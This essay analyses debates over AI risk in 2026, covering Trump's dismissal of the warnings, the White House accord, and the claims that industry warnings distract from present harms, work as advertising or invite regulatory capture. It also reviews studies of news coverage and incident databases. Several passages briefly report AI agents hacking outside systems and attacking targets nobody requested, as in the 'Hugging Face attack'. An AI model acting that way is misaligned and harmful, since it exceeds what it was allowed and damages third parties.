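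Trump responded on Monday 14 September, writing that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) also reports his claim that only China was happy about the campaign against AI.

Trump brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to the White House, where they signed a one-page accord that he called "morally binding". It provides for four layers of checks, including outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight, but mostly leaves the companies to police themselves. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the *New York Times* reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside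 systems.

### Where the accounts differ

Entman's four parts of a frame help locate the disagreements. The table includes two critics who accept that AI is dangerous. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, spoke to the Associated Press for ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) responds directly to Amodei's essay.

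| | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI agents could soon do catastrophic damage | Capabilities are outrunning safeguards, and competition makes this worse | Building AI too fast is reckless, but not building it deprives people of its benefits | Evaluators inside companies, a slower pace, international agreement |
| Coxon | Superhuman systems could escape control | Companies under competitive pressure | The companies are gambling with people's lives | A pause |
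| Trump | Fear of AI could cost America its lead | A conspiracy that pleases China | The warnings are a hoax | A strong president |
| Shoker | AI already helps to kill people in war | Talk of extinction pushes such dangers down the agenda | The change of subject is convenient for Silicon Valley | None stated |
| Karpf | Companies racing for money will do serious harm | Government does not restrain them | Good intentions don't qualify an industry to regulate itself | Government enforcement and liability |

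Amodei and Coxon largely agree on the problem and its cause but differ over the remedy, and Amodei's lets Anthropic keep building. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition creates a race to the bottom, but he wants the government to enforce the rules and doesn't think the industry should write them.

Amodei also wrote that it would be a mistake to treat the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure, because milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. This is a fair point, but if OpenAI's executives did ignore warnings, the attack also has a more ordinary explanation in the failures of particular managers rather than the speed of progress.

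### Whether catastrophe crowds out other harms

The first charge is that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. It dates back to at least 2023, when an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied by asking why people shouldn't care about both.

Shoker argued that companies are more comfortable discussing unproven threats than the environmental impact of data centres, uncontrolled hacking incidents, mass surveillance and AI in warfare. Hacking is a poor example, because Amodei built much of his case on it. Her other examples are better. When Amodei introduced AI's risks, he named loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, but not energy use or military AI.

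The distraction argument depends on several claims all being true, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses them separately. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw effort away from current harms. The paper doubts the first step, because a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investment, which then made people worry about extinction. Another version concerns technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation. The paper accepts that these executives could distract from current harms but questions whether talk of extinction made them prominent.

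Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make the public less concerned about AI's immediate harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms.

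These experiments were large, and the researchers registered their plans in advance, so the finding is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. It doesn't show what companies fund. A survey respondent can rate every harm as very worrying, but a company cannot assign the same safety researcher full-time to both loss of control and discrimination. The experiments also measured reactions to headlines, not the effect of years of coverage on executives. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

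In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and treats the study as proof that the distraction claim is false. A weaker version of the essay's argument is plausible, because some remedies address several problems. For example, an evaluator with an employee's access could check for discrimination as well as sabotage, if the job included both.

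The finding also makes company priorities harder to explain as a response to public opinion. If people worry most about immediate harms, a company that followed public opinion would not write a safety framework devoted to catastrophe. Campaigners have noticed the same pattern. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, while talk of extinction has not produced lasting mobilisation. Talk of extinction would therefore be an odd way to distract the general public.

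Attention to one harm is more likely to distract from others when they compete for the same fixed resource, such as a committee's hearings or the weeks of testing before a launch. The European Code dropped discrimination from its compulsory risks but kept loss of control, though the drafters gave a legal reason for this. Within companies, distraction depends largely on what staff would otherwise do. Someone who joined a developer to prevent human extinction would probably not have worked on labellers' pay instead.

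### Danger as an advertisement

The second charge is that warnings advertise the product. Critics reason that a model capable enough to threaten humanity must also be capable enough to do a company's routine work. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse him of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

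Customers are an unlikely audience for such a ploy. A bank that buys an AI agent wants it to follow instructions, and in the Hugging Face attack, agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to. Investors might react differently, because the same incident is evidence of the agents' ability. But shares slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay, as traders considered how a slower build-out would affect demand for chips and data centres.

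Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its share prospectus, which leaked in September. The warning is weak evidence that Anthropic talks about such risks to advertise itself, since a company selling shares has to disclose serious risks or face lawsuits from investors.

A better version of the charge is that the warnings advertise the company by presenting it as the careful one. ABC News reports that Anthropic and OpenAI saw Coxon's resignation as a chance to highlight their safety work when they needed fresh capital. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) openly describes such a benefit. He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes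 have a similar effect.

Amodei calls this a "race to the top", and it may well improve safety. It also favours the practices that recruits ask about. An engineer choosing between two developers may want to know how each guards against loss of control, but is less likely to ask what each pays its data labellers.

### Rules that suit the largest firms

The third charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry influences regulation so much that it serves the industry more than the public. Commentators with opposing politics made this charge within days of each other. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in the Alpena News by the conservative Erick Erickson, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier (a major American airline). *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026) is by Stoller, who comes from the anti-monopoly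 movement. Noah's *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), in the liberal *New Republic*, called Trump a fool for rejecting regulation, but Noah didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Even a sensible rule can protect large firms from competition. Suppose mandatory testing costs every developer $20 million a year. A company with sales of $50 billion would spend 0.04 per cent of its revenue on testing, while one with sales of $40 million would spend half. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources and officials know much less than the industry. Officials who recognise this gap then seek advice from the companies they are supposed to regulate.

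Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere, but argues that his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. A law requiring the tests Anthropic already runs would cost its rivals more than it would cost Anthropic. Karpf also doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent. Banks tolerate resident supervisors because the government requires it. An evaluator who earns a fifth of what the engineers nearby earn will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic, and one who earns the same as them will depend on funders invested in the company.

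Some evidence counts against the idea that companies want rules to keep out small competitors. Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly asks for lighter rules for smaller companies that don't build the most advanced models. An exemption would relieve the small firm in the example, but not a challenger about to catch up with the leaders. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), technology companies have seldom lobbied for new rules to keep out competitors, though large ones have often used existing rules to their advantage.

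*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of the subject, suggests that weak regulation is a bigger danger. The researchers interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States and counted how many interviews identified each channel of influence. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasized some goals.

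| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, or influence over researchers | 10 |
| Information management, or control over what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status, or deference to prestigious companies | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

More of the 17 experts named agenda-setting than any other channel, which fits the theory that power often lies in deciding what comes up for discussion. But these counts don't measure how often companies use a channel or whether it works, and a different group of experts might have given different answers.

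Companies' later conduct mostly fits the experts' fear of weak regulation. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models. Anthropic asked for a narrower bill and cautiously supported the amended version. The governor vetoed it. In 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund of more than $100 million for candidates who favour light regulation.

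In September 2026, some of the loudest accusations of regulatory capture also came from people who wanted no regulation. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) describes social-media accounts that accused people warning about AI of running a paid influence campaign, partly to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues that industry insiders and political groups promoted much of this criticism. Johnston campaigns for closer oversight of AI companies and acknowledges that well-funded groups are also trying to spread warnings about AI.

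By the end of September, the companies had signed an accord that allowed them to regulate themselves. They had not obtained a law that shut out competitors, if they were seeking one. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

### Scott Alexander's replies

In October, the blogger Alexander (2026) called all three charges "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* and gave three reasons.

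The first is that experts outside the companies are just as concerned. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72 per cent wanted safety research given higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest prize for their work on deep learning, now campaign about the danger. Yann LeCun, who shared the prize with them, runs an AI company and says he isn't worried.

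Universities aren't fully independent of the industry, since many of their students hope to work in it. But Alexander also points to people who gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Coxon resigned two months before his stock options would have vested. Both decisions are hard to explain as marketing.

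Alexander's second reason is that company leaders had the same fears before they founded their companies. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology, he debated the subject with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in a discussion preserved in a 62-page record. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he worried publicly about an arms race between developers. Altman wrote in early 2015, months before OpenAI's founding, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

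This is strong evidence that the leaders did not invent the danger to sell a product. It does not rebut Karpf's argument, because Karpf already accepts that Amodei means what he says. Sincere people can still propose rules that suit them and choose which of their beliefs to publicise. Alexander's own account includes a sign of commercial pressure. When an adviser whom Amodei had hired at OpenAI suggested a coalition to prevent an arms race, Brockman reportedly kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

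The third reason is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Trump inadvertently supported this point by asking when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The Pentagon had already tried to label Anthropic a security risk that year, and the government had temporarily banned one of its models. A company that wanted favours from Trump would be unlikely to choose a subject he regarded as a hoax.

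Still, the warnings did not ruin the companies. Anthropic's record share sale went ahead in November, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in September. A strategy that hurts the industry as a whole can also help the company with the best reputation for safety. Alexander's reasons are good arguments against the claim that companies conspired to invent the danger, but weaker ones against the claim that they emphasise the real dangers that suit them.

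### How a sincere belief can also pay

A company can quickly spread a belief that is useful to it by expanding some teams faster than others, even if nobody lies or changes their mind. For example, a hypothetical company might start with ten researchers who fear loss of control and ten who fear emotional dependence. The first group's work attracts recruits and reassures investors, so the company expands that group by 40 per cent a year. The second group's work embarrasses the product team, and that group grows by 10 per cent a year. After five years, the first group has about 54 people and the second about 16, so the first group's share has risen from half to more than three-quarters.

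The reasons people start AI companies can also affect which harms developers focus on. Someone who fears that a careless rival will build dangerous AI has a reason to build AI first and more carefully, but a person who fears that chatbots make lonely people lonelier has no such reason to start a chatbot company. People with the second fear become researchers, doctors or campaigners, so they are absent when founders set a developer's first priorities.

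The commercially useful part of Amodei's view is the claim that a careful company should help build a dangerous technology. Coxon agrees about the danger but wants a pause. Amodei writes that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, and that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead. Both claims may be correct, but they also support what Anthropic's shareholders would want.

Some people who share Amodei's fears criticise this reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. *What just happened?* argues that the AI safety community was unwilling until recently to criticise the companies building the most advanced AI. If so, its members had fewer chances to hear the case against joining those companies.

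The belief could still be true. People can have a financial reason to believe something true, as locksmiths do to believe that burglary is a risk. But agreement inside the industry is weaker evidence for the belief than agreement outside it, because people who reject the plan tend to leave or never join.

People's motives are easier to judge when acting on their beliefs would cost them money. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Karpf replies that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Altman did say he would delay OpenAI's share sale until the company could make "confident safety decisions", although OpenAI was still asking private investors for money. The evidence is mixed, but it fits the earlier judgement that conviction motivates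 much of the companies' safety work while commercial pressure limits it.

### Present harms, doomers and China

Critics and governments choose their words for effect too. The phrase "present harms" is useful to critics because it implies that other dangers are imaginary or far away, but people disagree about which harms it covers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee said apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The committee included cyberattacks among near-term security risks, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat them as potentially catastrophic. After the Hugging Face attack, a rogue AI agent was also a present harm, though a small one.

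The same paper argues that neither a focus on immediate harms nor one on distant utopias and dystopias adequately describes the dangers to poorer countries. It quotes an argument that rich countries' focus on extinction reduces future suffering while ignoring actual suffering. On this view, the important question is whose losses count, and those of data labellers in Kenya would not count whichever risk Western commentators focused on.

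In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) criticises science-fiction scenarios for expressing fear without suggesting realistic policy changes. He represents the plaintiffs in eight copyright cases about AI, so he has a professional interest in which harms people discuss.

Calling someone a "doomer" shifts attention from the warning to the person giving it. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden administration officials, and that he and his podcast co-hosts suggested the September backlash was a coordinated "psyop". In Stone's terms, this is an intentional story in which the people raising the alarm are the culprits. People can tell it without taking a view on whether an agent could take over the internet. Amodei also distances himself from the label. In January, Semafor reported that he had warned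 against both "doomerism" and dismissing the risks.

On the day of the White House accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". People who worry that AI could cause human extinction have long used almost the same word for the machine they fear, but Trump evidently meant it as praise.

All sides use the idea of a race. A photograph accompanying *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) shows protesters marching through San Francisco in July under the slogan "Stop the AI Race". In Trump's view, the race is against China, and any restriction on American companies helps China. Anthropic has used a similar argument for a different purpose. After the 2025 Paris AI summit, it listed the need for democracies to keep the lead alongside the risks of the technology, and Amodei still wants to restrict exports of advanced chips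 to China.

This shared concern with China makes any safety rule politically harder to defend, because its supporters must show that it won't make America lose the race. According to *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Alexander tries to show this by arguing that the United States has about ten times China's computing power, while safety regulations would add at most 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training a model. If a 2 per cent increase in cost reduced American computing power by the same proportion, the lead would shrink only from 10 times to about 9.8.

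The calculation is a good answer to Trump's objection to testing requirements. It doesn't apply to a deliberate slowdown, which would delay progress by months as well as cost money. That is presumably why Amodei's plan includes both coordination with China and continued export controls, which are meant to preserve the American lead while developers take more time.

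## Which AI risks the news covers and who responds

Between 2022 and 2024, news stories about harm from AI were more often about jobs, inequality and deliberate misuse than about human extinction. Company safety frameworks cover misuse and loss of control but have no thresholds for lost jobs or inequality. This difference suggests that news coverage doesn't directly set developers' priorities, though it could still influence them through legislators, customers or employees.

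### Six countries and seven kinds of risk

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, examined English-language articles published online in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They searched a database of world news for 40 terms related to AI and were able to download 31,252 articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o model picked out the articles that described an effect of AI and summarised each negative effect. It then sorted the summaries into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines dozens of earlier lists of AI risks. This produced 36,793 negative effects from 12,385 articles. On a sample of 300 effects, the model's sorting closely matched the researchers' own.

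The table gives the share of each country's articles that mention a risk in four of the categories. One article can count in several.

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxicity | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
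| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

Socioeconomic and environmental risks led in South Africa and the United States. Malicious use, which includes cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns, led in the other four countries, though only narrowly in Britain. Environmental risks probably made up little of the first category. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by the same researchers, sorted coverage from 27 countries into six categories, and environmental risks came last. Existential risks came fifth, so catastrophe did not dominate the news in those years, whatever its influence on company frameworks.

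Human-computer interaction, which includes over-reliance on AI and loss of human agency, was the least covered of the seven categories, appearing in 9.3 per cent of articles. Emotional dependence belongs in this category, but the sample ends before 2025, when reports about chatbots and suicide multiplied. The sample also leans towards free news sites, because paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from downloading more than four-fifths of the articles they had selected.

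Interest in AI risk has lasted longer than Downs's issue-attention cycle might suggest. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) describes AI risk as a persistent topic in the *Wall Street Journal* from 2016 to 2025, and as a small share of its articles before then. But AI risk is a broad topic, and coverage of individual harms could have risen and fallen during that period.

In the United States, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets covered different stories within the same categories of AI risk. Allaham and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check ratings to sort 69 American outlets into five groups from left to right. Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 36.1 per cent of articles from the furthest-right group and 24.9 per cent from the furthest-left group. The right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founders as people of colour and that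 ChatGPT favoured leftists. The left-leaning ones reported on mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour and on a pregnant woman whom police arrested after a false facial-recognition match. Right-leaning outlets also wrote more about malicious use (43.1 per cent, against 36.2) and less about socioeconomic and environmental risks (25.7 per cent, against 36.7).

Outlets differed in emphasis even on less partisan subjects. On over-reliance, left-leaning outlets wrote about doctors who accept a model's output without checking it, while right-leaning ones focused more on loneliness. On safety failures, left-leaning outlets wrote about weak guardrails, and right-leaning ones wrote about extinction. These contrasts come from examples the researchers selected, not from counts.

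A developer responding to news coverage of bias would therefore face contradictory demands. Adjusting an image generator to show a wider range of people would address one group's complaint but provoke the other's.

### Whose announcements become stories

Reporters depend on people who can supply a story by the deadline. A product launch comes with a date, a demonstration and a spokesperson. Data labellers have no press office, and a reporter who wants to describe their work may need weeks to find some who will talk.

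In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen reviews research on AI coverage as director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. A 2018 study of British outlets found that nearly 60 per cent of articles about AI centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements, and that a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada found that outlets treated AI mostly as business news and quoted very few critics. A review of 30 studies found "largely positive evaluations" in most of them. Nielsen also mentions a dissenting researcher, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who argues that some journalists promote extinction stories and so divert attention from present harms.

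French newspapers followed a similar pattern. Researchers analysed 13,795 articles that nine national papers published between 2012 and mid-2022. Coverage peaked in 2018, the year President Emmanuel Macron announced a national AI strategy. From 2016 to 2019, the papers most often named large technology companies, French and European politicians, carmakers, and defence and aerospace firms. Counts of names are weaker evidence than counts of quotations, since an article attacking Facebook also names Facebook. After 2020, left-leaning papers wrote more about facial recognition and civil liberties, while right-leaning ones concentrated on the economy and innovation.

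In ten years of coverage by France's leading newspapers, the French researchers found no distinct theme about AI's environmental impact or the low-paid piecework behind AI systems, such as data labelling. Their method detects only themes with a good deal of text, so individual articles on these subjects may exist.

Most of this research predates ChatGPT, and newer findings are more complicated. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They estimate that 33.1 per cent of the North American articles were negative, compared with 12.8 to 14.7 per cent in the other regions. North American articles were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson.

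But North American news is often negative about other subjects too. In a comparison set of non-AI articles from the same organisations, 40.8 per cent of the North American ones were negative, a larger share than in their AI coverage. Once Piper and Pearman accounted for negative tone, the gap in cautionary lessons shrank to 5 points. An executive who feels that American reporters are hostile to AI may be right that the coverage is negative, but the reason may be that their news is often negative whatever the subject.

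Piper and Pearman did not count who was quoted, so their study can't show whether industry still leads the coverage. The executives' warnings of September 2026 suggest that well-known insiders can still choose what the news covers, through warnings as well as product launches. Similarly, risk first became prominent in the French press in 2015, after Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter about autonomous weapons.

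### What the public and the press changed in Congress

In the simplest account of agenda-setting, the news influences the public and the public influences policymakers. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) tested these links for American AI policy from 2017 to 2019. He collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI to represent the public, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He used keyword lists to identify three frames: innovation (AI as a source of economic growth), ethics (bias, rights, safety and other social effects) and competition (the contest with China).

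Schiff's main method compares weekly totals. In simplified form, the model is:

yₜ = βxₜ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the number of messages about AI from Congress in week t, and xₜ is the number from the public in the same week. The coefficient β measures how much the two move together. The remainder, nₜ, follows an ARIMA time-series model, which accounts for each week's tendency to resemble the last. Without it, two totals both growing for unrelated reasons would seem connected.

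The table shows how much one group's output rose above its weekly average when another group's output rose by one standard deviation, a typical fluctuation. Asterisks mark results that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Influence | All AI messages | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public on Congress | 22.4%* | 20.2%* | 13.1% | 3.7% |
| *New York Times* on Congress | 13.1%* | 18.0%* | 13.6% | 3.7% |
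| Congress on *New York Times* | 8.5%* | 9.0%* | 6.1% | 1.2% |
| *New York Times* on public | −0.1% | 0.3% | 1.9% | −0.9% |

A second method, which models all three groups together and looks for effects over the following weeks, found much the same pattern for the public and Congress. Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress's attention to AI in general and to AI as an economic issue, but has no special role in drawing attention to AI's social and ethical effects.

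That conclusion is sound if "no special role" means that the public has no more influence on ethics than on other subjects. There is less support for the stronger claim that Congress listens only when the public talks about economics. Members of Congress averaged about two messages a week on ethics, so a real effect would be hard to detect. If the two estimates are treated as independent, a rough calculation from the published figures puts the difference between the innovation and ethics effects at less than one standard error, which chance could easily produce.

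The "public" here is also unrepresentative, since people who use #AI often work in the industry. On French Twitter in roughly the same years, the largest group posting about AI shared technology and business news. Americans who lost a job or a loan because of an algorithm probably didn't use the hashtag.

The results do not fit the simple account well. *New York Times* coverage had no detectable effect on the public, although both the newspaper and the public were linked to Congress. This test is much narrower than the Chapel Hill study, since it covers one newspaper and people who already followed AI. Still, it suggests that a harm can get legislators' attention without first alarming the public. Over three years, the share of Congress's messages about AI that used the ethics frame grew from almost none to about half, while the public's share rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8. Academics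 and campaigners may have prompted Congress's concern, but Schiff did not measure their influence.

### Customers, regulators and staff

Companies rarely respond publicly to news coverage of their AI failures. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures. The database's editors had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses. Only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. Most of the others recorded reactions from parents, politicians or other outsiders, or quoted a spokesperson whom a journalist had approached. A company can fix a problem without announcing it.

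Of the routes from news coverage to company action, the one through regulators and courts has the best evidence. Among incidents that drew a response, Richards and colleagues found seven in which a system had harmed its users and the same company had built and run it. In three, the company was held to account by legislators or under existing trade and data laws. In the other four, the company mostly issued a statement or temporarily switched off a feature. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) also attribute several product changes, including Meta's decision to shut down Facebook's face recognition, to pressure from regulators, courts or the press. This doesn't prove that coverage was necessary, since a serious harm attracts both reporters and regulators.

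Company filings offer indirect evidence of how customers respond. Firms listed in the United States must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so a harm that drives customers away should eventually appear in their filings. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents from public databases to the filings of the companies responsible. In 1,049 cases, the company had not previously disclosed that type of risk, and it did so by its next regular filing in only 99 of them. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led the company to add wording about the specific product, technology or harm.

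The filings covered 67 per cent of technical failures, but only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation or damage to news publishers. A typical story about an incident apparently costs a large company too little to interest its investors, especially when the victims aren't its customers. Companies' disclosures seem to depend more on general conditions than on single stories. The share of incidents whose risk type went undisclosed fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026, and companies began disclosing many kinds of risk at about the same time, after ChatGPT's release. The study leaves out OpenAI, which isn't listed and had more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

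Customers can get a developer's attention, as they did when they complained about ChatGPT's sycophancy, but those users had noticed the problem themselves. It is harder to show that people leave a product because of harms they have only read about.

The evidence that news coverage influences developers through their staff comes mainly from Amodei, who says recruits favour companies with responsible practices. His company benefits from this belief, though he is also well placed to know. In the best-known resignations, Coxon and Kokotajlo created news coverage by leaving, rather than responding to it. Developers could test how coverage affects customers and staff by comparing cancellations and job applications before and after a bad story, but they have little reason to publish the results.

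### Counting harms with news reports

It is hard to tell whether the news neglects a harm by comparing coverage with public records of real incidents, because those records come largely from the news. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 6,129 came from a monitor that groups news reports automatically. Allaham and colleagues took nine of their 40 search terms from articles in the AI Incident Database. A harm that reporters ignore will be missing from both the coverage and the records, so comparing the two will seem to show that coverage is about right.

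Incident databases select further from what the news publishes. Editors have submitted many of the AI Incident Database's reports, almost all of them in English. According to Richards and colleagues, one prolific submitter said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or when they ran out of time. In another database, the AIAAIC Repository, 46.9 per cent of incidents were in the United States and 6.5 per cent in Britain, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025).

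Slow harms are also harder to record as incidents. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that both databases define an incident as a single event, and the AIAAIC adds that it should be sudden. A man who gradually stops seeing his friends does not fit either definition. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which draws on 1,331 incidents involving children, also says that such records undercount dependency. It adds that every account came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or other third party, and none from a child.

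Trends are hard to read too. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that a raw count mixes together, which amounts to:

recorded incidents = exposure × rate of harm × share of harms recorded

They applied this to American conversations in which people sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

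| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Rate of harm | 60% | 33% |
| Individual cases in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 6 |

By these estimates, total harm rose by about two-thirds and the rate per conversation fell by nearly half, but someone who saw only the database would think the danger had tripled. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for its own models to every chatbot. The last two rows also count different things, since most bad replies don't lead to an injury that a newspaper would report.

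Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are still informative if the reporting bias stays constant, but it may not. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI brings more incidents into the database, while each incident becomes less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. It suggests that the second effect is probably much larger.

The databases are still useful as a minimum count, because a documented harm such as a wrongful arrest happened regardless of how the editors found it. Better records would need sources that don't depend on newsworthiness, such as surveys, medical registries or developers' own logs. The EU AI Act requires companies to report some serious incidents to authorities, but not to the public. Developers vary in what they disclose from their logs. OpenAI has published an estimate of how many of its users show signs of suicidal planning, but as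 of May 2026, Google had published no such figure for Gemini.

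## How scandals and lawsuits change company priorities

A single bad news story rarely leads a company even to mention a new risk in its filings. Yet some scandals have made companies change a product within days, while others have had little visible effect. The cases differ in who was hurt, whom the victims could sue and how much a fix would cost the company.

### Three companies named, two left out

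The closest thing to a controlled comparison predates today's chatbots. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used photographs of members of parliament, which included far more women and people with darker skin than the usual test sets. All three made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. The published study, Gender Shades, named the companies.

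Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. In the table, the gap is the difference between a program's highest and lowest error rates among the groups.

| Company | Named in Gender Shades | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap in points, 2017 | Gap in points, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
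| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points at the named companies. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4 per cent of these women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5 per cent, though neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

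How the researchers released their results may have helped. They sent the results privately to the three companies in December 2017, about seven weeks before the *New York Times* covered the study. IBM had a new version ready after 66 days, in time for the researchers to mention it when they presented the study, and the other two followed after about six months. Because the study named three competitors, a company that did nothing risked looking worse than its rivals.

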